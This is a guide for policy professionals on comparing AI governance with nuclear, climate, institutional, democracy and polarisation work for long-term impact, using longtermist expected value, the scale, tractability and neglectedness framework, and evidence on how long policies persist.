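# Comparing AI governance with other policy areas for long-term impact: a guide for policy professionals

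## The question and the terms it uses

A forty-year policy career comes to about 80,000 working hours. Someone who wants to use that time to improve the long-term future has to choose a policy area, meaning a field of public policy that a person could work in. Long-term impact is the expected effect of an action on how well things go over centuries or longer, compared with what would have happened without it. Work in several areas could plausibly have such an effect, but the areas are hard to compare. For example, a weapons inspector and an electoral reformer have almost no measure of success in common.

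The comparison covers six areas. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe AI governance as devising norms, policies and institutions that make the development of artificial intelligence beneficial for humanity. This can mean writing testing requirements for powerful models or negotiating limits between governments. People in nuclear nonproliferation try to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons and to make existing ones less likely to go off. They negotiate treaties, support inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and argue for taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. Climate policy includes carbon prices, clean-energy subsidies and preparation for a warmer world. Institution design concerns the rules by which governments decide, such as constitutions, voting systems and public funds with a long-term mission. Democracy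 promotion supports elections, courts and a free press in countries where these are weak or under attack. Work on polarisation aims to reduce hostility between political camps, for instance by changing voting rules or the way social media platforms rank posts.

### Longtermism, and doing without it

Longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned with ensuring that the far future goes well. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further and argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of people's actions today. They define the far future as everything after roughly the next hundred years.

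Their argument starts from the claim that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, illustrates this with broken glass left in a forest. If a child steps on it, the injury is just as bad if it happens a century later. The argument then turns to the number of people still to come, which is about 10¹⁴ if humanity lasts a million years, roughly the span of a mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is far higher, at 10²⁴, because they give some weight to space settlement and to conscious digital minds.

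The remaining premise is that something people do now can change that future without the effect fading. Greaves and MacAskill base it on the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that, once reached, tends to last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example. If the world may soon settle into one of several such states, and an action changes how likely each one is, the effect lasts as long as the state does.

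Expected value links the premises. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bill that has a one-in-ten chance of passing and would save 1,000 lives if it passed has an expected value of 100 lives, which is more than that of a guideline certain to save 60. By the same reasoning, if 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, cutting near-term extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

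The numbers behind the conclusion are uneven in quality. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark is antimalarial bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. On the smaller population estimate, further asteroid detection saves 0.00003 lives per $100 and pandemic preparedness 0.02, both fewer than bednets. Work on AI safety and policy saves far more, at 100 lives per $100, but that figure comes from judgement. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert it in one case out of a hundred. Anyone who distrusts those two assumptions has to rely on the very large population estimates instead.

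Another worry is that nobody can tell whether an action will make the far future better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, and missed the value of science. They reply that expected value already accounts for ignorance, and that an attempt to make AI safer is more likely to help than to backfire. This reply is persuasive for a telescope survey but weaker for policy, where specialists often disagree even about whether a measure helps or harms, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge about efforts to reduce nuclear risk. Greaves and MacAskill also grant that the argument fails if welfare counts for even modestly less just because it comes later, and that it may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

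The argument requires only that one option beat bednets, so even if it succeeds, it cannot rank six policy areas. Greaves and Tarsney similarly argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish a minimal form of longtermism but leave open whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

The comparison does not require accepting longtermism. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on it, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They project that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. If the package lowered the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, each American's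 risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points, because such an event would kill at least five people in every nine. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 lives saved in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year over ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost, and about four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The weak part of the calculation is the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley argue is plausible but have not measured.

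### Catastrophe, risk factors and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A ban on engineering a pathogen that could kill everyone is meant to prevent one. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. A government that stores grain against a nuclear winter is preparing for one.

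80,000 Hours illustrates why the distinction matters by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1 per cent worse for someone who counts only people now alive, but far worse for someone who also counts future generations, because it prevents everything that would have followed.

This affects how policy areas compare, even for analysts who agree on every probability. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 0.1 per cent. His figure for existential catastrophe from AI is 10 per cent. On those numbers, AI is about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a disaster on the scale of billions of deaths,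 and a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

Definitions vary, so a risk estimate is of little use without its definition. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which includes extinction. Congress wrote its own definitions into law in 2022. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, "existential risk" covers only human extinction, while "global catastrophic risk" covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense but not under the statute. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, some based on lost expected value and others on lost potential.

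A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of a catastrophe without being one itself. Tension between great powers is the standard example. A crisis hotline between two militaries lowers the chance that a false alarm ends in a nuclear launch, even though it removes no warheads. Tension also gives countries a reason to neglect safety in a race to build advanced AI, so a policy that eases it can reduce more than one danger.

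Lock-in is a state in which an institution, regime or set of values is very hard to change for a very long time. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats it as a stricter form of path dependence. Path dependence means that an earlier choice makes some later choices harder, as when a subsidy favours one energy source. Lock-in makes those later choices impossible, and a constitution that no lawful procedure can amend comes close to it.

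History has few examples of lasting lock-in, partly because rulers depend on people whose loyalty can waver. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could make lock-in last longer, because a regime could make its AI supporters permanently loyal and governments could use advanced AI to make binding commitments of indefinite length. Lock-in could be good or bad, depending on what was in force when it happened.

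### What one person changes

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. Suppose a legislative aide drafts a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and another office would have introduced the same rule two years later. The aide's counterfactual impact is two years of reporting, however long the rule stays in force.

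Marginal impact is the difference that one more person or dollar makes, as opposed to the average effect of all of them. The two can differ greatly, as they do in asteroid defence. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012, and by then it had tracked over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that it cut extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100. Finding the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres wide would cost up to $1.2 billion, and their figures imply a reduction of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100, less than a thousandth as much. A field's impressive record is therefore weak evidence for joining it, and is sometimes evidence that the most cost-effective work has already been done.

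### Two routes to long-term impact

Policy can affect the far future by preventing a catastrophe, or by improving the institutions and values that endure if none occurs. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures both effects on one scale. He uses a curve whose height at each date is the value of everything happening in the world at that date. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which equals its average height, v̄, times its duration, τ. If a policy multiplies humanity's chance of surviving the present period by a factor γ, the expected gain is (γ − 1)v̄τ. The same formula gives the gain from a policy that multiplies the value of every future moment by γ.

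If a policy raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent, γ is 81/80, or 1.0125, so the policy adds 1.25 per cent to the expected value of the future. To match it, an institutional reform would have to make the whole future 1.25 per cent better. Speeding up progress adds much less value. In a future of a million years, bringing all human progress forward by one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival.

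Lasting improvements must meet an extra condition, although the formula seems to treat the routes equally. They must be changes that would never have come about otherwise, and most good reforms would probably have arrived eventually. Extinction, by contrast, is irreversible by definition. Ord thinks proposed improvements meet this condition most easily where lock-in is coming, because values that improve before then could stay improved.

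The case for preventing extinction is strongest if it is good to bring happy people into existence, which many people doubt. Improving what endures can avoid this dispute. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the dispute doesn't affect a choice between a well-run and a badly run AI-dominated future, because a large population exists either way. The two routes overlap in one case. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would destroy most of humanity's prospects, so stopping it counts as preventing an existential catastrophe, even though the tools are institutional.

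| Policy area | Main route | How the effect could reach the far future |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Both | Lowers the chance that people lose control of AI or that a few people use it to seize power; shapes the rules in force if lock-in comes |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | Preventing catastrophe | Makes a war that kills billions less likely |
| Climate | Preventing catastrophe, mostly as a risk factor | Limits famine and displacement that could feed conflict |
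| Institution design | Improving what endures | Changes decision rules that later governments inherit |
| Democracy promotion | Improving what endures | Keeps rulers removable, so that later generations can correct mistakes |
| Reducing polarisation | Preventing catastrophe, as a risk factor | Makes it easier for governments to agree on and keep long-term policies |

The table shows only where the emphasis lies. A better-designed parliament may also handle a nuclear crisis better, and an arms-control treaty can create an inspectorate that lasts for decades.

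### The problem, the margin and the job

People who disagree about priorities are often answering different questions. Some ask which problem is largest, while others ask where one more person would help most. The answers can differ because some large problems already attract enormous effort. 80,000 Hours estimates total climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year and spending against worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. It also estimates that roughly 1,000 people work on the alignment and control of AI, and only tens work directly on the danger that someone uses AI to concentrate power. Greaves and MacAskill treat neglect as crucial to their own case, and are not sure the case would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

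Which job a particular person should take is also a separate question. Suppose an average recruit does three times as much good in AI governance as in nuclear policy, but a certain arms-control lawyer would be five times as productive in nuclear policy as in AI governance. That lawyer should stay in nuclear policy. 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI risks as the top problem, similarly says that an excellent job working on a second-tier problem is better than a mediocre one working on a first-tier problem. It also warns against ruling out a dramatic change of field too quickly, because many people it advised did not expect to be useful on AI or pandemics but later were.

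Keeping these questions apart gives the comparison its order:

1. Score each area by its scale, its tractability and how neglected it is, for a first estimate of what one more person adds.
2. Estimate how long a policy change in the area would last, and for how much of that time it would not have existed anyway.
3. Put a probability on the catastrophes the area could prevent, stating the threshold and the period each time.
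4. Check those estimates against the record of what policy work in the area has achieved.
5. Combine the results, then vary the doubtful inputs to see whether the ranking holds.
6. Compare actual jobs, taking account of personal fit, experience and timing.

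## Scoring an area by scale, tractability and neglectedness

A first estimate of how much one more person would add to a policy area depends on three factors: how much is at stake, how readily effort turns into progress, and how much effort the area already gets. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the method around 2013 to help a new grantmaking programme choose its causes. His *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014) applied it to American politics. It defined importance as the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large policy victory, tractability as the prospects of winning one, and crowdedness as how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals.

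Karnofsky did not multiply the factors together, because GiveWell could judge each of them only coarsely. Its staff thought they could sort areas into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant, but had limited confidence even in this. On tractability, they could recognise areas where a window of opportunity was opening and crowded areas stuck in a stalemate, but could distinguish little in between. They therefore favoured areas that clearly stood out on one factor and did at least as well on the others as areas that stood out similarly. This method is enough to draw up a shortlist, but it cannot show whether a huge, crowded area is better than a smaller, neglected one.

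### Three ratios

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave the factors a mathematical form. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, was modelling the value of research and had not set out to reproduce the informal method, but the resulting formula had three parts that matched it. 80,000 Hours later presented a quantitative version. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the definitions:

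- Scale (importance) = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person

When an assessor multiplies scale, tractability and neglectedness, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person, or marginal impact. Neglectedness is one divided by current effort. One recruit increases effort by 0.1% in a field of 1,000 people and by 0.001% in a field of 100,000.

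Suppose problem A has a scale of 100, in whatever unit of good the assessor prefers, and 1,000 people work on it. Doubling the number of workers would solve 2 per cent of the problem. Problem B has a scale of 10 and 100,000 workers, and doubling that number would solve 5 per cent of it.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 100 | 10 |
| Current workers | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share solved by doubling effort | 2% | 5% |
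| Good done by doubling effort | 2 | 0.5 |
| Good done per extra worker | 0.002 | 0.000005 |

One more worker does 400 times as much good in A as in B. A's scale is ten times as large and it is a hundred times as neglected, which gives a factor of 1,000, but B is 2.5 times as tractable, which reduces the factor to 400. The last row of the table divides the gain from a doubling evenly among the recruits. If returns diminish, the first recruit achieves more than the last. On a logarithmic curve, the first recruit achieves 44 per cent more than the average in both areas, so the ratio doesn't change.

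The result estimates the value of extra work on each problem, not how much the world should spend on it in total. In a talk called *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) distinguishes absolute priority, which is how much effort a problem deserves from everyone, from marginal priority, which is how much an extra unit of effort would achieve. Climate change may rank near the top in absolute priority but much lower in marginal priority, because it already gets so much attention. Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for anyone with a much better way of making progress than the typical work in the field. Marginal priority is what matters to an individual choosing a career, but a government planning its whole budget often needs to know absolute priority.

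### Why crowding lowers the value of extra work

Dividing by current effort makes sense only if progress gets harder as effort accumulates. Let W be the effort going into a problem and X the share of it solved. If each doubling of W solves the same further share, progress is logarithmic:

X = a ln W + constant

The number a measures how easy the problem is. Differentiating gives the progress from one more unit of work:

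dX/dW = a/W

So the value of extra work is proportional to 1/W. For example, a field a hundred times as large as another needs a hundred times as many recruits to double. If doubling achieves the same amount in both fields, each recruit to the larger one achieves a hundredth as much.

One reason to expect logarithmic returns is that we may not know how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate to the nearest factor of ten, and suggests that lobbying for systemic change may be among them. Someone who cannot tell whether a campaign will take ten, a hundred or a thousand years of work might give each possibility the same chance. If the plausible range runs from x to y units of work, the chance of success within z units is ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x). One further unit then adds about 1/(z ln(y/x)), which is again inversely proportional to the effort so far.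 If z units have not solved the problem, the easier possibilities are ruled out, and the chance that the next unit succeeds becomes about 1/(z ln(y/z)), which is a little higher but still includes the factor 1/z.

The other reason applies to a whole field. If a field contains many separate problems of very different difficulty, people tend to solve the easiest ones first. Cotton-Barratt points to American drug development, where new approvals have accumulated at a roughly steady pace while spending grew exponentially. This fits logarithmic returns, though running out of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. The other examples come from science, manufacturing and household consumption. Cotton-Barratt extends the rule to lobbying for related policy changes, but without data on lobbying. The rule is therefore a reasonable default for policy areas, but nobody has tested it well there.

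The assumption of logarithmic returns is also least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root one in young fields. On a square-root curve, the next worker is ten times as valuable in a field with a hundredth of the current effort, rather than a hundred times as valuable, as on a logarithmic curve. A's lead in the example would still be 400, because the example specifies what a doubling would solve in each problem. But an analyst who assumes that a doubling solves the same share of a small field as of a similar one a hundred times larger would overstate the small field's advantage tenfold if returns follow a square-root curve.

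### Where the problem ends and whose effort counts

If a critic counts 10,000 workers on problem A, by including civil servants and academics who contribute under other job titles, the same formula gives 0.0002 units of good for one more worker. A's lead then falls from a factor of 400 to a factor of 40.

The correction is right if the 2 per cent referred to doubling all 10,000 workers, in which case the lead is 40. But the assessor may have estimated the effect of going from 1,000 specialists to 2,000, which increases the true total of 10,000 by only 10 per cent. If that increase solves 2 per cent of the problem, a full doubling would solve about 15 per cent, and the lead would be about 290. The assessor can count specialists alone or everyone who contributes, as long as the tractability estimate is for doubling the same group.

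Estimates of scale and neglectedness should also cover the same work. If institution design is credited with the benefits of good decisions throughout government, its workforce should include the auditors, parliamentary clerks and political scientists who also improve those decisions. Counting only the few people who describe their job as institution design is an easy mistake, and it makes the area look more neglected than it is. If only those specialists are counted, the estimate of scale should be limited to what their methods can affect.

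Even when the count is consistent, a narrow problem often scores better than the broad one that contains it. Nuclear risk as a whole may be fairly crowded, while very few people plan how to feed survivors of a nuclear war. That difference is useful for deciding where to work within nuclear risk, but comparing that one promising project with all of climate policy would be misleading. The comparison should use either areas of similar breadth or the best part of each area.

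Crowdedness also varies by type of work and source of funding. Karnofsky noticed that a policy area can have plenty of academic research but almost no think-tank work, or a lot of money from interest groups but none from foundations. Someone who can draft legislation needs to know how many others draft legislation in the area, because an area that is crowded overall may still have few people who do.

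The last choice is between effort to date and effort per year. Cotton-Barratt first takes the case of a sole funder deciding whether to spend now or a year later, and there the relevant figure is everything spent so far. For someone who joins a field where others will carry on regardless, the relevant figure is what they spend each year, because an extra year's worth of effort brings the solution forward by about a year. The rough formula in this second case is

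benefit per dollar = pB/(R ln(y/z))

where B is the annual benefit of a solution, R is annual spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. Cotton-Barratt tries it on nuclear fusion, with $5 billion spent a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has now. The answer is $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. Most policy recruits are in the position of joining others, so annual effort is usually the better count for them. The formula assumes, however, that a late solution still has its full value from then on. A treaty that arrives after the war it was meant to prevent has lost most of its value, and for such problems the assessor has to estimate the chance of success before the deadline.

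### How much tractability can vary

Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate because it concerns work that nobody has done yet. Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that it also varies the least across problems.

The argument's baseline is a problem where doubling the effort would solve 10 per cent in expectation. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve 1 per cent, so solving a tenth of it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable at all are more tractable than that, and gives the example that a thousandfold effort would have far more than a 10 per cent chance of starting a colony on Mars. At the other extreme, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but few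 large and neglected problems are that easy. Most candidates therefore lie between 1 and 100 per cent per doubling, a hundredfold range.

This range helps in checking claims that tractability cancels out a large difference in scale. Kwa imagines someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times as large as another but replies that it might be 100 times less tractable. That would put the two causes at opposite ends of the whole tractability range, so the claim needs specific evidence. A hundredfold error in relative tractability would not erase A's 400-fold lead in the worked example, but it would erase a 40-fold lead.

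Cotton-Barratt had reached a similar view from the formula for problems of unknown difficulty. The amount of work still needed affects the result only through a logarithm, ln(y/z), where y is the upper limit on the work needed and z is the effort so far. If the upper limit is ten times the effort so far, the logarithm is 2.3, and if it is a million times, 13.8, so a 100,000-fold disagreement about the upper limit changes the result only sixfold. Tractability can still be very low in this model if there is little chance that any amount of work will succeed, or good reason to think that success would take far more effort than has been made so far.

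Kwa similarly limits the argument to problems that have roughly logarithmic returns, are solvable in theory, and have some plan of attack. Teleportation fails the last two tests, since the laws of physics may forbid it and nobody knows where to begin. In policy, a plan of attack means something like a bill that a legislature could pass or a limit that inspectors could verify. "Make governments care about the distant future" has no such plan until someone specifies one.

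One objection in the comments on Kwa's essay was that the argument assumes its conclusion. Kwa replied that it assumes tractability stays about the same as effort on a problem grows, and derives from this that tractability differs little between problems. Another objection was that a long effort without progress is evidence of low tractability. A student who has tried every known technique on a mathematics problem may reasonably put the chance of solving it in the next doubling of effort below 1 per cent. A third concerned interventions that could do either good or harm. The commenter cited the AI governance grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser as saying that almost all the interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. If the harms are as large as the benefits, expected tractability is close to zero and far outside the range. This last objection is the most serious for policy work,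 where a badly drafted law can entrench the wrong rule.

The range can also mislead when an area's boundary is vague. If an area has a scale of 10 and doubling effort solves 2 per cent of it, the doubling does 0.2 units of good. If the area is then widened to include a neighbouring problem worth 990 that nobody has any idea how to affect, the same doubling still does 0.2 units of good, which is 0.02 per cent of the new total. An assessor who refuses to go below 1 per cent will score the doubling at 10 units, fifty times too high. The range is therefore safe for comparing well-defined problems, but not for something as open-ended as "the good use of advanced technology".

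### Leverage, for areas where returns do not diminish

Some work doesn't get harder as more of it is done. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each hour of hauling removes about as much as the last, so neglectedness is irrelevant. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, point out that the standard definition of tractability gives an odd result in this case. A given percentage increase in effort solves more of the problem the more people already work on it, so measured tractability rises with crowding even though the work is no easier.

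They propose replacing neglectedness with leverage. Let W₀ be the total work needed to solve the problem and X₀ the level of progress that counts as a full solution. Then

dX/dW = (X₀/W₀) × leverage

The first factor is the average progress per unit of work over the whole job, which measures how easy the problem is overall. Leverage is the progress from the next unit of work divided by that average. As effort grows, leverage falls if returns are logarithmic, stays constant if they are linear, and rises if they are increasing.

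Coalition-building can have increasing returns. Suppose a campaign needs 100 years of staff work to persuade 50 governments to sign a treaty. It wins over only ten in the first 60 years of work, because few governments want to move first, and the other 40 in the remaining 40. A year of work therefore secures a sixth of a government early on and a whole one later. Leverage, the ratio of each figure to the campaign's average of half a government per year, rises from one-third to two. Someone who joins late achieves six times as much per year of work as someone who joins early, even though the campaign is more crowded by then.

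Early staff may deserve some credit for the later successes, since their work made those successes possible. A commenter on Kwa's essay points out that raising spending on COVID-19 vaccines from $1 million to $2 million could not have delivered them to billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could. Small early sums are valuable mainly when they attract later ones, and in that emergency much larger spending was certain to follow anyway. So before calling a half-built coalition crowded, an assessor should ask how much more it must grow before it can win, and whether others will get it there without help.

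### Objections to scoring areas

People may neglect an area because they have tried it and found it hopeless. Another commenter on Kwa's essay had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but could not find any organisation working on it to fund. The first recruits to such an area have to build the institutions that later ones could join. The logarithmic formula doesn't help here, because it makes the value of an extra worker proportional to 1/W, which is infinite when there are no workers. Neglect is a better sign when something other than difficulty explains it. For example, future generations cannot vote or lobby, which gives politicians a reason to ignore them even where useful measures exist. An assessor should be able to name such a reason before counting neglectedness in an area's favour.

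An assessor can also count the same fact twice. Karnofsky noted that the factors overlap, because judging how important a victory would be requires some idea of which victories are possible, and gaps in existing efforts are a reason to think an area tractable. Someone might mark climate policy down on neglectedness because many people work on it, and again on tractability because they have already made the easy gains. Applying the ratios strictly avoids this. The size of the current workforce should count only towards neglectedness, while tractability should reflect what a given percentage increase in resources would achieve, taking into account the strength of political opposition and the quality of available plans.

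Even with strict definitions, multiplying average scores gives the wrong answer when the uncertainties are linked. Suppose a danger has an even chance of being grave, with a scale of 100, or mild, with a scale of 1. Doubling effort solves 0.1 per cent of the problem if it is grave and 10 per cent if it is mild, so either way it does 0.1 units of good. But the average scale is 50.5 and the average tractability is 5.05 per cent, and their product is about 2.6, some 25 times too high. MacAskill and colleagues give the general rule that the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations. This matters most for speculative dangers, which may be worst in the cases where policy can do least. Multiplying the factors within each scenario and then averaging the results avoids the error.

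A more basic objection is that people work on particular bills, inspections and negotiations, not on whole areas. The value of this work varies widely within an area, so it may be better to estimate it directly. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis does this without needing a count of how many people already work on the problem. Direct estimates also avoid any assumption about diminishing returns.

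A direct estimate of an intervention's impact should take precedence over the area score when there is good evidence for it. Often there isn't, and the central number, such as Shulman and Thornley's reduction of 0.1 percentage points, is itself a judgement. It can be easier to judge separately how large a risk is, how many people work on it and what twice as many could achieve, and an implausible answer to one of these questions is easier to spot. A career will also outlast any one bill, which is another reason to score the whole area. The score is most useful for deciding where to look, and directly estimating the impact of the best two or three projects in each leading area is a good check on it. If the projects look far worse than the score implied, the most likely mistakes are defining the problem too broadly or undercounting the people working on it.

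### A common yardstick

Comparing the scale of areas as different as missile treaties and electoral reform requires a common unit. This guide compares the six areas by the reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe, or the equivalent gain in long-run value, from 1,000 extra years of work. That is 25 forty-year careers, or 100 extra people working for a decade. The comparison assumes average recruits to each area and leaves personal fit to be considered when choosing a job.

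An area might account for 1 percentage point of existential risk over a stated period and have 1,000 workers, where doubling the workforce for ten years would remove 2 per cent of that risk. Adding 100 people for the decade would increase the workforce by 10 per cent and, on a logarithmic curve, deliver about 14 per cent of the benefit of doubling it. This would reduce existential risk by 0.00275 percentage points, or about one chance in 36,000, so each of the 25 careers would contribute roughly one chance in 900,000. Spreading the work over a decade matters in a small field, because adding 1,000 people in a single year would double the workforce, and the later recruits would achieve less than the first.

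Converting an estimate per dollar into one per year of work requires the cost of a year of work. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI imply that spending $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If a year of policy work costs $200,000 including overheads, $1 billion pays for 5,000 years of work, so each 1,000 years of work lowers the risk by 0.0002 percentage points.

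Ord's formula makes it possible to compare reducing risk with improving the future humanity will have if it survives. If humanity's chance of survival is 80 per cent, the example's risk reduction of 0.00275 percentage points is worth as much as making the whole future about 0.0034 per cent better. An electoral reform that 25 careers could bring about would match this only if it improved the future by that much on average, over its entire length. Whether it would do so depends on how significant the change is, how long it persists and how much of it would have happened anyway.

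Under this unit, a nuclear war that kills billions but allows recovery counts only through its effect on later dangers and on the kind of civilisation that emerges. The lives lost in the war itself add almost nothing to the score. A reader who gives those lives independent weight should score them in a second column, with its own threshold for a global catastrophe, because the two columns may rank the areas differently.

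## Estimating how long a policy change lasts

The counterfactual impact of passing a law depends on how long the law stays in force and on how much of that time a similar one would have been in force anyway. MacAskill and colleagues split this impact into three factors. Let T be the time a policy is in force if it passes now, and V the value it produces in that time. Let ΔT and ΔV be the amounts that passing it now adds to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

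- Significance: Sig = ΔV/ΔT, the average value of each extra year
- Persistence: Per = T, the total time in force
- Contingency: Con = ΔT/T, the share of that time that depends on passing it now

When an analyst multiplies the three, the durations cancel and leave ΔV, the value added.

Suppose a law would be in force for 80 of the next 100 years if it passes now, and for 40 if it fails now, because later legislators might revive it. Persistence is 80 years, contingency is one half, and the gain from passing it now is 40 years of benefit. If the law saves ten lives in each year it is in force, passing it now saves 400 lives. Counting all 80 years would overstate this as 800. The durations can be averages over uncertain outcomes. A law with an 80 per cent chance of being in force in any given year of the century has an expected duration of 80 years.

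Significance depends on which years are gained by passing the law now. Suppose it would save 15 lives a year for the first 40 years, while a hazard is at its worst, and five a year for the next 40, an average of ten a year. If the law would otherwise pass 40 years later, passing it now adds only the first 40 years, so the gain is 15 lives a year, or 600 in total.

The formulas don't work when someone improves a policy without making it last longer, because ΔT is then zero. For this case, MacAskill and colleagues define significance as V/T and contingency as ΔV/V. If better funding raises the value of a safety inspectorate from 10 to 12 units a year over a fixed life of 50 years, V is 600 and ΔV is 100. Contingency is one sixth, and the product of significance, persistence and contingency is again the value added, 100. Much policy work is of this kind, since officials spend more time running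 existing programmes than creating new ones.

All three factors belong to the estimate of an area's scale, not its tractability.

### What close referendums show

Analysts who estimate the value of advocacy have often assumed that a successful campaign brings a policy forward by about five years. Under that assumption, the law in the example would be in force for 75 years even if it failed to pass now. The campaign would gain only five years, so contingency would be one sixteenth and the campaign would look an eighth as valuable.

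The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested this kind of assumption in a doctoral paper at Stanford, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). The paper traces the history of more than 800 state policies that American voters approved or rejected in referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, so simply comparing winners with losers would mislead. The paper instead uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and below a cut-off. A measure that wins 51 per cent of the vote is much like one that wins 49, so if their later histories differ, the likely reason is that one passed and the other failed.

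Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly won were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly lost. Many of the losing policies became law within the first years or decades after the vote, but few did after that. These proportions are roughly the same as in the worked example, so one half is a reasonable starting point for the contingency of a closely fought state law.

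Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy gains 100 extra years or more on average, though 50 to 100 would be defensible to allow for other ways the benefits could fade. The higher figure relies on extrapolation. If passing a policy raises the chance that it is in force by an average of 50 percentage points over the first century, that century contributes 50 extra years. The other 50 have to come later. If the gap is still 40 points at year 100, it would have to take almost 90 years to halve, which nobody can observe yet. But the first century alone gives ten times the conventional five years.

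The most likely explanation is that people stop paying attention. A referendum usually takes place when interest in an issue is unusually high. Afterwards interest returns to normal, and few people will spend money and time on repealing a measure that passed or reviving one that failed. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters change their minds once a policy is in force, or that policies build their own support. Trivial policies don't explain the result either, because neither a policy's judged importance nor its projected budget effect predicted how long the gap lasted.

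The gap was smaller for policies that directly affected more people or had more news coverage before the election season. It also seems smaller where politicians can bargain over the details. Taxes and bills in Congress often come back in a weaker form after a defeat, so the vote affects the policy's strength more than its existence. The gap may also be smaller for policies with broad support, which are more likely to pass eventually. In Freitas-Groff's simulation, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55 per cent support.

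For a campaign adviser, winning a vote matters less if the same supporters would try again after a defeat. Freitas-Groff estimates that if nobody else would ever propose the measure, a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points. This is a reason to favour neglected policies even where diminishing returns don't apply.

Freitas-Groff also checked the result for congressional legislation and for referendums abroad. Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute that supported the research, says the result held in both, but those samples are much smaller and cover shorter periods.

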